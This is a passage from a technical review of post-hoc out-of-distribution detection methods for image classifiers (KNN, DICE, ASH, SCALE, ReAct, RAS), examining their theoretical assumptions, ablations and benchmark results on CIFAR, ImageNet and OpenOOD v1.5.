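For CIFAR-10, with k = 50 and m = 512, the first term is $(50/50{,}000)^{1/511}$, or 0.987. For ImageNet, with k = 1,000 and m = 2,048, it is 0.997. Halving the ImageNet value with k unchanged would take about $10^{616}$ times as many training images. The second term is much smaller, at 0.14 for CIFAR-10 and 0.03 for ImageNet. The constant in front is unknown, so a value of 0.997 does not mean the error is 99.7%. However, the bound does not show that the estimate is accurate or that a realistic amount of extra data would improve it.

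No other method can guarantee a much lower error under the same assumptions. Zhao and Lai prove that any estimator's worst-case error is at least proportional to $N^{-1/(d+2)}$, which is 0.993 for ImageNet (N = 1.28 million images, d = 2,047 dimensions). Nearest neighbours reach this rate if k grows in proportion to $N^{2/(d+2)}$. That expression is about 1 for ImageNet, whereas Sun and colleagues chose k = 1,000 by validation, so the theory doesn't help in choosing k here.

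The prospects would be better if the features occupied far fewer dimensions than the sphere has. The table shows the first term for ImageNet with fewer dimensions and k still at 1,000.

| Dimensions d | First term with 1.28 million images | With 100 times as many images |
|---|---|---|
| 2,047 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

If ID features lie on a d-dimensional surface within the sphere, the number of training images in a small ball around a point on that surface grows in proportion to $r^d$. The density estimate then contains $r_k^d$ in place of $r_k^{m-1}$. It still falls as $r_k$ grows, so KNN ranks the images in the same order. Applying the bound, however, would require extending Zhao and Lai's proof from ordinary d-dimensional space to a curved surface and showing that a network's features lie on or near such a surface.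 OOD features may also lie off the surface. KNN can still detect them because they are far from every training image, but that depends little on an accurate density estimate.

The bound also requires the density to stay above a positive limit wherever ID images occur, which is a problem because a threshold that rejects 5% of them lies where they are rare. Zhao and Lai also study densities that approach zero and find the estimate inaccurate in the tails, where the k-th neighbour is far away and the ball covers areas of very different density. The estimate is also inaccurate near the edge of a bounded region, because part of the ball lies outside the region. If the region's shape is unknown, no estimator's largest error is guaranteed to approach zero as the amount of data grows.

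A detector only needs to rank images correctly, which is easier than estimating their density. With 2,047 dimensions, a 1% increase in $r_k$ lowers the density estimate by a factor of about 700 million, but thresholding the distance $r_k$ avoids such extreme numbers. KNN can therefore work well even if its density estimates are useless. Experiments are needed to show how well it ranks real images.

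### SCALE: a condition on mean and standard deviation

Xu and colleagues derive a condition under which scaling helps detection and pruning harms it. Their argument concerns $Q_p/Q$, the share of an image's total activation that comes from its strongest units. Here p is the percentile written as a fraction, such as 0.85. SCALE's multiplier grows as this share shrinks.

They assume that the activations of an image follow a rectified Gaussian distribution, which is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ whose negative values become zero. All units share the same μ and σ, but ID and OOD images have different values. Their proposition states that if

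$$\frac{\mu^{\text{ID}}}{\sigma^{\text{ID}}} > \frac{\mu^{\text{OOD}}}{\sigma^{\text{OOD}}},$$

then, for some range of percentiles, the strongest units hold a smaller share on ID images than on OOD images:

$$\frac{Q_p^{\text{ID}}}{Q^{\text{ID}}} < \frac{Q_p^{\text{OOD}}}{Q^{\text{OOD}}}.$$

We can see why by computing the share for a network with many units. Let ρ = μ/σ, let φ be the standard normal density, and let $z_p$ be the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The average of such a variable above $z_p$ is

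$$C(p) = \frac{\varphi(z_p)}{1-p}.$$

As long as the p-th percentile of the activations is above zero, the activations above it average μ + σC(p), and they make up a fraction 1 − p of the units. Dividing their sum by the sum of all rectified activations gives

$$\frac{Q_p}{Q} = \frac{(1-p)\,\big(\rho + C(p)\big)}{\rho\,\Phi(\rho) + \varphi(\rho)}.$$

The standard deviation cancels, so the share depends only on ρ and p. Differentiating shows that the share falls as ρ rises. A higher ratio of mean to standard deviation makes the activations more even, so the strongest units contribute less of the total.

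Suppose σ is 1 for both groups, μ is 1 for ID images and 0.5 for OOD images, and p is 0.85. The top 15% of units then hold 35% of the activation on an ID image and 44% on an OOD image. The next table gives the average activation per unit after each edit.

| Edit | ID | OOD | ID divided by OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.083 | 0.698 | 1.55 |
| Pruning alone (ASH-P) | 0.383 | 0.308 | 1.24 |
| Pruning and scaling (ASH-S) | 6.48 | 2.97 | 2.18 |
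| Scaling alone (SCALE) | 18.31 | 6.72 | 2.73 |

Pruning removes 65% of the activation on the ID image but only 56% on the OOD image, so it brings the two closer together, while scaling moves them further apart. Reversing the condition on the ratios reverses both effects.

The step from activations to energy scores is less secure. For scaling, the step is simple if the bias is zero, because every logit is then multiplied by the same factor as the features. For pruning, Xu and colleagues rely on the ReAct paper's result that changes in the logits are proportional to changes in the activations. But pruning, like ReAct's clipping, can raise a logit while lowering the total activation, because some of the activations it reduces may have negative weights.

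Xu and colleagues support the Gaussian assumption with chi-square tests on individual images. The average p-value was 0.296 on ImageNet and ranged from 0.083 to 0.262 on five OOD sets. They consider the assumption reasonable because these averages exceed 0.05. But p-values would average about 0.5 if the activations were Gaussian. The lower averages suggest that the activations for many images are not Gaussian, though the model may still be a useful approximation.

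The SCALE paper also uses C(p) to explain why SCALE works best at the 85th percentile. It says detection gets worse at high percentiles because C(p) starts to fall there, but the formula for C(p) rises throughout, from 1.55 at p = 0.85 to 2.06 at 0.95 and 2.67 at 0.99. The paper's other explanation is more convincing. At very high percentiles, so few activations remain above the threshold (about 20 units for the top 1% on ResNet-50) that the ratio $Q/Q_p$ becomes unreliable.

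### Testing SCALE's condition

Guglielmo and Masana computed the ratio of mean to standard deviation in OpenOOD's four main setups. Three use ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes), and the fourth uses a ResNet-50 for all of ImageNet. All four have rectified features, as the theory requires. In three of the four, the ratio was higher for OOD images than for ID images, so the condition failed there. The exception is probably the ResNet-50 setup, the only one where OOD images have more peaked activations than ID images.

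They also measured the difference in shares directly:

$$\Gamma(p) = \frac{Q_p^{\text{OOD}}}{Q^{\text{OOD}}} - \frac{Q_p^{\text{ID}}}{Q^{\text{ID}}}.$$

SCALE requires a positive Γ so that ID images get the larger multiplier. Where the condition failed, Γ was negative for most percentiles. Guglielmo and Masana conclude that in these setups, pruning separates ID from OOD images better than scaling does over a broad range of percentiles.

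Their AUROC results for ASH-P, which only prunes, and SCALE, which only scales, allow a check of how well the condition predicts detection.

| Known classes | Network | Energy | ASH-P | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 90.00% | 89.47% | 85.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 80.15% | 80.34% | 81.29% |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | 87.51% | 88.02% | 90.29% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 84.03% | 85.44% | 90.42% |

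Scaling did considerably worse than pruning on CIFAR-10, as predicted. But it beat pruning on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, where the condition apparently fails too. Tuning on held-out OOD images may have selected percentiles at which Γ is positive or close to zero. SCALE's score also combines the multiplier with the original logits, so comparing average shares can't fully predict how the score ranks individual images.

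The results for pruning on ImageNet don't all fit the theory either. The theory predicts that pruning will make detection worse there. AUROC did fall steadily as Xu and colleagues pruned more activations, but in Guglielmo and Masana's test, ASH-P improved on the plain energy score by 1.4 points.

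## Ablations: which parts of each method do the work

An ablation changes or removes one part of a method and keeps the rest fixed, so any change in the result comes from that part. DICE needs ablations because the variance lemma holds no matter which weights DICE removes.

### How much pruning DICE needs

Sun and Li varied the sparsity parameter p on their ResNet-50 for ImageNet and DenseNet-101 for CIFAR-10. The accuracy columns show how well the pruned layer would classify ID images.

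| p | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet accuracy | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.41% | 75.20% | 26.55% | 94.50% |
| 0.1 | 40.25% | 73.38% | 21.92% | 94.33% |
| 0.3 | 34.70% | 73.57% | 21.75% | 94.35% |
| 0.5 | 34.58% | 73.80% | 21.76% | 94.35% |
| 0.7 | 34.75% | 73.82% | 21.76% | 94.35% |
| 0.9 | 40.10% | 73.36% | 21.76% | 94.38% |
| 0.99 | 75.79% | 63.28% | 57.57% | 60.81% |

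Most of the gain from sparsifying comes from removing the tenth of the weights with the most negative average contributions, which pull a logit down on ID images. On ImageNet, removing them lowers FPR95 by 18.2 points, compared with 23.8 at the best setting. On CIFAR-10, it lowers FPR95 by 4.6 points, compared with 4.8 at the best setting. Removing these weights also lowers ImageNet accuracy by 1.8 points, but pruning further, up to p = 0.7, doesn't lower it any more.

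The weights in the middle of the ranking have little effect on detection. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.7 removes another 819,200 weights from the ImageNet network, but FPR95 varies by at most 0.2 points. Sun and Li explain that these weights' contributions are small and vary little on both ID and OOD images. This makes p easy to choose on the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 networks. Sun and Li used Gaussian noise to choose p = 0.7 for ImageNet, which was 0.17 points worse than the best value they tried. At p = 0.99, about 20 weights per class remain on ImageNet and about three on CIFAR-10, and both detection and accuracy collapse.

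### Which weights to remove

To test the choice of weights, Sun and Li compared DICE with four common pruning rules on ImageNet, all at p = 0.7.

| What the rule removes | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.41% | 86.17% |
| Random weights | 76.28% | 76.55% |
| Random units | 83.91% | 64.98% |
| Weights closest to zero | 52.81% | 87.08% |
| Units with the smallest weight vectors | 90.80% | 49.15% |
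| Weights with the lowest contributions (DICE) | 34.75% | 90.77% |

Sparsity alone does not improve detection, since three of the four alternatives do worse than no pruning. The fourth, removing the weights closest to zero, improves detection by 5.6 points but keeps large negative weights. Sun and Li attribute the remaining 18.1-point difference from DICE to these weights.

Removing units with small weight vectors reduced detection to chance on ImageNet. On the DenseNet for CIFAR-10, it left FPR95 unchanged at 26.55%, and on CIFAR-100 it raised FPR95 only from 68.45% to 68.48%. Many units in these smaller classifiers apparently have almost no influence on any logit, which would also explain why the CIFAR-10 results stay flat from p = 0.3 to p = 0.9.

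Sun and Li also varied which contributions the pruned layer keeps. "Lowest" here means most negative. The DICE figures are averages over five training runs, so the CIFAR-10 value differs slightly from the one in the sweep.

| Contributions kept | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.55% | 68.45% |
| Highest (DICE) | 20.83% | 49.72% |
| Highest and lowest | 24.25% | 59.93% |
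| Random | 62.12% | 77.48% |
| Lowest | 91.87% | 99.70% |

Keeping the lowest contributions as well as the highest worsens FPR95 by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.2 points on CIFAR-100. DICE's results have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points across training runs on either dataset, so the evidence is much clearer on CIFAR-100. Keeping only the lowest contributions makes FPR95 on CIFAR-100 worse than the 95% that random scores would give. We would expect this if ID images activate the units more strongly than OOD images do, because negative weights would then lower the ID images' logits more.

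The "highest and lowest" averages exactly match, on both datasets, those that Sun and Li's detailed results list for removing the weights closest to zero. The two rules are similar, but one ranks weights by their contribution and the other by their size. The matching numbers therefore suggest that a single experiment appears under two names, so it should count only once. Both rules keep large negative weights, so the comparison with DICE still shows that removing those weights helps.

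### Does DICE work by reducing noise?

In discussing the sweep, Sun and Li argue that the contributions at the negative end vary most on OOD images, so removing them reduces noise the most. This fits the sweep better than their original explanation, that many weak units each add a little noise to the logits of OOD images, because pruning the weak contributions in the middle changes almost nothing.

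But removing a negative contribution also raises the average logit, which helps detection if the unit is more active on ID images. On CIFAR-100, p = 0.1 already widened the gap between the average largest logits of ID and OOD images. The ablations therefore can't separate the effect of less noise from that of a wider gap. A direct test, which Sun and Li did not try, would replace each pruned contribution with its average on ID images. This would remove the contribution's variance without changing the average ID logit.

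DICE's pruning also helps when the score is maximum softmax probability (MSP) instead of energy. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the FPR95 of MSP from 48.73% to 43.67%, almost as large an improvement as for the energy score. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change MSP, so pruning must also improve the differences between logits.

A related method ranks the weights in another way. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure how much the energy score reacts to a small change in each weight. Differentiating the energy score gives

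$$\frac{\partial S_{\text{energy}}(x)}{\partial W_{ic}} = p_c(x)\,h_i(x),$$

where $p_c(x)$ is the softmax probability of class c. The sensitivity of a weight is the average size of this derivative over the training images. It is high if the unit is active on images that the classifier assigns to class c, even if the weight itself is negative. Their method removes the weights with the lowest sensitivities and a few with the highest.

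Chen and colleagues argue that weights with low sensitivity on ID images tend to be more sensitive on OOD images, so removing them lowers OOD logits more. This explanation relies on averages and doesn't need a reduction in variance. However, their formula for the drop in the logit uses the absolute value of each weight, as if all the removed weights were positive, when removing a negative weight actually raises the logit. They also report that removing a very small number of the most sensitive weights improves detection and removing many worsens it, which fits DICE's rule of keeping strong positive contributions.

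### One mask for all classes or one per class

DICE ranks all weights together, so a class can lose all of its weights. *Comprehensive OOD Detection Improvements* (Lakkapragada, Raff and colleagues, 2024) changes only this step, with a version called DICE-COL that removes the same share of weights from every class. They tested it on the networks from OpenOOD.

| Known classes | Near-OOD AUROC, DICE | Near-OOD AUROC, DICE-COL | Far-OOD AUROC, DICE | Far-OOD AUROC, DICE-COL |
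|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.34% | 84.15% | 84.23% | 88.38% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.38% | 79.10% | 80.01% | 80.06% |
| ImageNet-200 | 81.78% | 81.73% | 90.80% | 90.80% |
| ImageNet | 73.07% | 73.65% | 90.95% | 90.86% |

DICE-COL shows a clear gain over DICE only on CIFAR-10. Lakkapragada and colleagues set p to 0.9 for DICE-COL but don't give the value used for each DICE result, so part of the gain may come from a difference in p.

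Even with this gain, pruning hurts detection on CIFAR-10. DICE-COL averages 87.0% over the six OOD sets, while Guglielmo and Masana report 90.00% for the plain energy score in the same setup. Sun and Li found the opposite on their DenseNet, so the benefit of pruning on CIFAR-10 depends on the network or the test sets.

### What KNN needs from the features

Sun and colleagues ran their main KNN ablations on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with supervised contrastive loss, the setting they call KNN+. Normalising the features to equal length had by far the largest effect. It lowered FPR95 by 61.05 points, to 38.47%. Without it, the detector would accept about 99.5% of OOD images, which is worse than the 95% a random score would accept.

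Müller and Hein's *Mahalanobis++* (2025) tests how feature length affects the related Mahalanobis score by shrinking the features of OOD images without changing their direction. When the features were about half their original length, the detector accepted every OOD image as in-distribution. But one of the paper's vision transformers did well without normalisation, so the problem doesn't affect all networks equally.

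Guglielmo and Masana compared Mahalanobis detectors with and without normalisation on five networks. Normalisation lowered the standard detector's FPR95 on four of them, from 69.5% to 46.2% on CIFAR-10 for example, but raised it from 49.5% to 52.0% on a ResNet-50. For RMDS, which subtracts a distance to the training data as a whole, normalisation worsened the results on three of the five networks. A detector that already compares two distances seems to depend less on feature vectors having equal lengths.

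KNN's performance also depends on which layer's features it uses. During contrastive training, the network has an extra module, the projection head, which compresses the 2,048 penultimate features into 128. KNN worked better with the penultimate features than with the projection head's output on all four OOD sets. Sun and colleagues suggest that the larger vector preserves more information.

Compression by itself does not always worsen detection. Lakkapragada and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to keep only the directions in which ID features vary most. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, KNN with 128 directions came within 0.2 AUROC points of KNN on the full features. But on ImageNet, keeping 1,024 directions lowered AUROC from 71.10% to 68.82% on near-OOD sets and from 90.18% to 85.93% on far-OOD sets. Directions in which ID images vary little can still help identify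 OOD images, because OOD images may vary much more in them.

### How many neighbours and training images KNN needs

Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k with 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the ImageNet training images. The best FPR95 was similar for every sample size. The best k was 1,000 with all the images and 10 with 1% of them, which matched the values they had used.

The full comparison also includes a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy loss.

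| Training | FPR95, all images | FPR95, 1% of images | AUROC, all images | AUROC, 1% of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (KNN) | 54.68% | 54.32% | 84.37% | 84.59% |
| Supervised contrastive (KNN+) | 38.47% | 39.18% | 90.91% | 90.55% |

One per cent is about 13 images per class, so on these test sets KNN works with only a rough outline of where each class lies and doesn't rely on finding a training image that closely resembles the test image. This might change for classes with small, unusual subgroups, which a random sample could miss.

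Averaging the distances to the k nearest images gave about the same FPR95 as using only the k-th distance, when each version used its own best k. Averaging alone is therefore unlikely to make a KNN variant behave very differently. Sun and colleagues prefer the k-th distance because their theorem applies to it.

### Other detectors on the same features

KNN+ might do well simply because contrastive training produces good features. To test this, Sun and colleagues ran five older outlier detectors on the same features from a CIFAR-10 network.

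| Detector | How it scores an image | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LODA | Histograms of random projections | 76.38% | 62.59% |
| Isolation forest | How few random splits isolate it | 65.49% | 76.98% |
| One-class SVM | Its position relative to a learned boundary | 52.27% | 65.16% |
| Local outlier factor | Density around it relative to that around its neighbours | 40.06% | 93.47% |
| PCA | Deviation in directions where ID features vary little | 37.26% | 83.13% |
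| KNN+ | Distance to the k-th nearest training image | 11.07% | 97.93% |

Good features are not enough, because the choice of detector changes FPR95 by up to 65 points. Avoiding a Gaussian assumption does not alone explain the advantage either. The five alternatives also avoid that assumption, yet the Mahalanobis score, which fits Gaussian classes, had an FPR95 of 16.52% on the same features.

The local outlier factor is the method most similar to KNN, since it also uses distances to neighbours. It compares the density around an image with the density around its neighbours, so an ID image slightly outside a very dense group can look unusual even though it is close to many training images. Contrastive training may make this more common because it produces compact classes. Sun and colleagues chose k for KNN from ten values but used one fixed setting for each older method, so tuning the local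 outlier factor could narrow the difference in performance.

### Adding ReAct to DICE and KNN

ReAct caps high activations, which neither DICE nor KNN does. Sun and Li tested it with DICE on ImageNet. All the figures are FPR95.

| OOD set | DICE | ReAct | DICE and ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 25.63% | 20.38% | 18.64% |
| SUN | 35.15% | 24.20% | 25.45% |
| Places | 46.49% | 33.85% | 36.86% |
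| Textures | 31.72% | 47.30% | 28.07% |
| Average | 34.75% | 31.43% | 27.25% |

Adding ReAct's clipping to DICE improves results on all four sets, which supports the view that DICE leaves some harmful contributions in place. Adding DICE to ReAct helps mainly on Textures, which improves by 19.2 points, while SUN and Places get slightly worse. Without Textures, the combination averages 27.0%, which is worse than the 26.1% for ReAct alone. Sun and Li report an average gain over ReAct of 5.78 points, but the averages in their results differ by only 4.18.

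Sun and colleagues found a larger gain for KNN+ on ImageNet, where clipping activations with ReAct lowered FPR95 from 38.47% to 26.45% and raised AUROC from 90.91% to 93.76%. KNN uses neither the final layer's weights nor the logits, so clipping can't help only by lowering logits. It must also improve the directions of the feature vectors. Normalisation cannot do this, because it divides all activations by the same number and leaves a peak just as large relative to the rest.

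### Raising and lowering activations separately

ReAct only lowers activations, and Xu and colleagues conclude that cutting high activations helps while removing low ones hurts. Ranked Activation Shift (RAS) changes activations in both directions, so Guglielmo and Masana tested each direction on its own. With $h_{\pi(j)}$ again the j-th largest activation and $\mu_j$ the ID average for that rank, the two partial versions are

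$$\text{lower only: } \min(h_{\pi(j)},\, \mu_j), \qquad \text{raise only: } \max(h_{\pi(j)},\, \mu_j).$$

The peaked image from the earlier example has activations (4, 0.6, 2, 1, 0.4). With the profile (3, 2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.5), only lowering activations gives (3, 0.6, 2, 1, 0.4), and only raising them gives (4, 0.8, 2, 1.2, 0.5). The next table shows the average change in AUROC, in points, relative to the plain energy score.

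| Known classes | Raise only | Lower only | Both (RAS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.13 | +1.53 | +0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.88 | +1.16 | +1.53 |
| ImageNet-200 | +1.86 | +1.01 | +2.45 |
| ImageNet | +2.17 | +2.01 | +2.86 |

Lowering alone and raising alone each help on average in all four setups, so RAS is not just a more elaborate form of clipping. Lowering is more reliable, since it improved AUROC on all 22 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, while raising reduced it on five. On CIFAR-10, combining the two loses most of the benefit of lowering, mainly because full RAS does worse on handwritten digits and house numbers.

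Guglielmo and Masana attribute the gains mainly to a smaller spread in the energy scores. A rough check is to take the scores' means and standard deviations and divide the gap between the average ID and OOD scores by their combined spread, as in the section on DICE's variance lemma.

| Edit | CIFAR-10 gap | CIFAR-10 spread | Ratio | ImageNet gap | ImageNet spread | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
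| None | 3.13 | 2.27 | 1.38 | 4.85 | 5.03 | 0.96 |
| Raise only | 2.58 | 1.92 | 1.34 | 4.94 | 4.59 | 1.08 |
| Lower only | 2.60 | 1.77 | 1.47 | 4.31 | 3.83 | 1.13 |
| Both | 2.01 | 1.52 | 1.32 | 4.39 | 3.64 | 1.21 |

On ImageNet, the ratio rises with every edit and is highest for full RAS, consistent with the AUROC results. On CIFAR-10, full RAS reduces the spread the most but reduces the gap even more, and lowering is the only edit that improves the ratio. The ratio is too crude to predict the other two versions' small gains on CIFAR-10, because it treats the scores as normally distributed and averages over different OOD sets.

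In all four setups, lowering activations to the profile reduced the average ID score more than the average OOD score, which complicates the usual explanation that clipping works by lowering OOD scores more. On ImageNet, the ID average fell by 0.99 and the OOD average by 0.47. Detection improved anyway because the standard deviation of the ID scores fell from 4.38 to 3.29, so fewer ID images scored as low as OOD images. ReAct uses one cap for all ranks, so its effect on the averages may differ.

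## Benchmark comparisons on convolutional networks

Choosing between methods requires results on the same network and the same OOD images, which the early papers provide only in part. The comparisons below use convolutional classifiers trained with ordinary cross-entropy loss. They begin with tests that the methods' inventors published from 2021 to 2023, followed by independent tests.

### DICE and KNN on ImageNet

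Sun and Li tested DICE, and Sun and colleagues tested KNN, on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet with the usual four OOD sets. The two papers give the same figures, to two decimal places, for all five baselines they share, so their results can be compared set by set. All figures in the table are FPR95.

| OOD set | Energy | Mahalanobis | DICE | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (species) | 55.72% | 97.00% | 25.63% | 59.77% |
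| SUN (scenes) | 59.26% | 98.50% | 35.15% | 68.88% |
| Places (scenes) | 64.92% | 98.40% | 46.49% | 78.15% |
| Textures | 53.72% | 55.80% | 31.72% | 10.90% |
| Average | 58.41% | 87.43% | 34.75% | 54.68% |

The two papers may not have used exactly the same network, even though their baseline figures match, because researchers often copy these figures from earlier papers. Sun and Li report an ImageNet accuracy of 75.20%, while Sun and colleagues report 75.08%. This small difference could come from how they resized the images and is unlikely to explain gaps of 20 to 34 points between the two detectors.

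DICE beats KNN by 32 to 34 points on the species and scene photographs, but KNN beats DICE by 21 points on Textures. KNN has a lower average false positive rate than the energy score only because of Textures. On the other three sets, KNN averages 68.9% and the energy score 60.0%. Even with Textures included, KNN's average AUROC is slightly worse than the energy score's, at 84.37% against 86.17%. DICE reaches 90.77%.

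These averages depend on which sets the benchmark contains. SUN and Places both consist of scenes, so scenes count twice. If the two sets counted as one, KNN's average would fall to 48.1% and DICE's to 32.7%.

A likely reason for the pattern is that KNN uses only the direction of the feature vector. A close-up of a woven or cracked surface contains no object, so it probably activates a combination of units that no ImageNet class does. A photograph of a plant or a kitchen contains leaves, furniture and backgrounds that also appear in ImageNet's training images, so its feature vector may point in a similar direction to theirs. DICE can still reject such a photograph if its activations are too weak to produce a large logit.

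Neither paper tests this explanation, but the Mahalanobis score shows the same pattern. Its best result by far is on Textures, while on scenes it accepts more than 98% of OOD images, which is worse than chance. Its Gaussian assumption cannot be the only cause of the poor results on scenes, because KNN does not make that assumption and also does badly there. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a term based on neighbours, and its success also suggests that logits and distances help detect different OOD images.

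### ASH on ResNet-50 and MobileNet

Djurisic and colleagues compared ASH with earlier methods on the same four OOD sets, using a ResNet-50 and a MobileNet with 1,280 penultimate features. The table shows their averages.

| Method | ResNet-50 FPR95 | ResNet-50 AUROC | MobileNet FPR95 | MobileNet AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 58.41% | 86.17% | 62.39% | 84.91% |
| ReAct | 31.43% | 92.95% | 45.02% | 89.47% |
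| DICE | 34.75% | 90.77% | 41.92% | 89.60% |
| DICE with ReAct | 27.25% | 93.40% | 31.64% | 92.68% |
| ASH-P | 50.32% | 89.04% | 57.15% | 87.34% |
| ASH-B | 22.73% | 95.06% | 35.66% | 92.13% |
| ASH-S | 22.80% | 95.12% | 38.67% | 90.95% |

On ResNet-50, ASH-B and ASH-S are almost tied on average but differ on every set. ASH-S is better on iNaturalist and on Textures, where its FPR95 is 11.93%, against 21.17% for ASH-B. ASH-B is better on both sets of scenes, where ReAct also beats ASH-S. ASH-B has a lower FPR95 than ReAct on all four sets, but on Places the difference is only 0.4 points.

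On MobileNet, DICE combined with ReAct has the lowest average FPR95, four points below ASH-B. It beats ASH-B on SUN, Places and Textures and is 0.8 points worse on iNaturalist. Djurisic and colleagues describe DICE combined with ReAct and ASH-B as comparable. They ran DICE on MobileNet themselves and had no reason to favour it, since they developed a competing method. DICE also outperforms ReAct on MobileNet, whereas ReAct is ahead on ResNet-50.

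ASH's lead on ResNet-50 needs more caution, because Djurisic and colleagues took the other methods' figures from earlier papers. They report 76.13% accuracy for their network, about a point higher than in those papers, so the tests were not identical. Xu and colleagues later tested ReAct and ASH-S under one protocol. ASH-S still had the higher AUROC, with 79.63% against ReAct's 77.38% on near-OOD sets and 96.47% against 93.67% on far-OOD sets.

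### CIFAR results on two different networks

Sun and Li tested DICE on CIFAR using a DenseNet-101 and the usual six OOD datasets. The ASH and SCALE papers reused this setup, so their results can be compared with DICE's.

| Method | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.73% | 80.13% | 92.46% | 74.36% |
| Energy | 26.55% | 68.45% | 94.57% | 81.19% |
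| Mahalanobis | 31.42% | 55.37% | 89.15% | 82.73% |
| ReAct | 26.45% | 62.27% | 94.95% | 84.47% |
| DICE | 20.83% | 49.72% | 95.24% | 87.23% |
| ASH-P | 23.45% | 64.53% | 95.22% | 82.71% |
| ASH-B | 20.23% | 48.73% | 96.02% | 88.04% |
| ASH-S | 15.05% | 41.40% | 96.61% | 90.02% |
| SCALE | 12.57% | 38.99% | 97.27% | 90.74% |

On CIFAR-100, DICE lowers the energy score's FPR95 by 18.7 points but beats the Mahalanobis score by only 5.7 points. Sun and Li highlight a lead of up to 12.55 points over ReAct in their introduction, but that result is also from CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, ReAct alone did better than DICE alone.

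Only ASH-S outperforms existing baselines by a wide margin on CIFAR, although Djurisic and colleagues write that "all ASH variants profoundly outperform existing baselines" there. ASH-B leads DICE by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on CIFAR-100, which is less than DICE's standard deviation of about 1.6 points between training runs. ASH-P has a higher FPR95 than DICE on both datasets.

Sun and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for KNN on CIFAR-10 and only five OOD sets, leaving out LSUN-Resize. The figures below are again FPR95.

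| OOD set | Energy | KNN |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 54.41% | 27.97% |
| Textures | 55.23% | 26.74% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 27.52% | 24.68% |
| LSUN-Crop (scenes) | 10.19% | 18.50% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 42.77% | 47.84% |
| Average | 38.02% | 29.15% |

KNN's average FPR95 of 29.15% and DICE's 20.83% come from different networks, which makes them hard to compare directly. The energy score's FPR95 is 38.02% on this ResNet-18 and 26.55% on the DenseNet. That 11.5-point gap is twice DICE's improvement over energy. The omission of LSUN-Resize may account for part of the gap, but classification accuracy does not help explain it, because the two networks are almost equally accurate, at 94.2% and 94.5%.

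Comparing each method with the energy score on its own network removes some of this difference. DICE's FPR95 is 22% lower than the energy score's, and KNN's is 23% lower. But the same percentage reduction may be harder to achieve on one network than on the other, so these results do not establish which detector is better on CIFAR-10.

The results for individual sets resemble those on ImageNet. KNN makes about half as many errors as the energy score on textures and house numbers, which look least like photographs of objects, but does worse than the energy score on two of the three sets of scenes.

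### One protocol for all methods: OpenOOD v1.5

For OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on the same networks. They trained a ResNet-18 three times on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 and averaged the results. For ImageNet, they used a single pretrained ResNet-50.

For each method with parameters, an automatic search picks the setting with the highest AUROC on validation images. The OOD validation images come from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR networks and from OpenImage-O for the ImageNet ones. Zhang and colleagues made sure that the OOD test sets share no categories with these images. This is stricter than tuning on test images, as some earlier papers did, but a user would still need a collection of real OOD images to repeat it.

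The following table gives the near-OOD AUROC.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03% | 80.27% | 83.34% | 76.02% |
| Energy | 87.58% | 80.91% | 82.50% | 75.89% |
| DICE | 78.34% | 79.38% | 81.78% | 73.07% |
| KNN | 90.64% | 80.18% | 81.57% | 71.10% |
| ReAct | 87.11% | 80.77% | 81.87% | 77.38% |
| ASH | 75.27% | 78.20% | 82.38% | 78.17% |
| SCALE | – | – | – | 81.36% |

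The far-OOD AUROC is higher in almost every case.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.73% | 77.76% | 90.13% | 85.23% |
| Energy | 91.21% | 79.77% | 90.86% | 89.47% |
| DICE | 84.23% | 80.01% | 90.80% | 90.95% |
| KNN | 92.96% | 82.40% | 93.16% | 90.18% |
| ReAct | 90.42% | 80.39% | 92.31% | 93.67% |
| ASH | 78.49% | 80.58% | 93.90% | 95.74% |
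| SCALE | – | – | – | 96.53% |

SCALE appeared after Zhang and colleagues ran these tests. Its figures come from Xu and colleagues, who used the same ImageNet benchmark and report the same results for MSP, energy and ReAct. Their results for ASH-S are slightly higher than those in the ASH row, probably because the row uses a different version of ASH or a different percentile.

On near-OOD images, the newer methods often fail to beat MSP, the oldest score in the table. None beats it on ImageNet-200, and only KNN does on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the plain energy score does best, beating MSP by 0.6 points. ReAct, ASH and SCALE clearly improve near-OOD detection only on the full ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues suggest that near-OOD detection has improved more slowly partly because researchers mainly used far-OOD sets to design and test their methods.

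### No single winner

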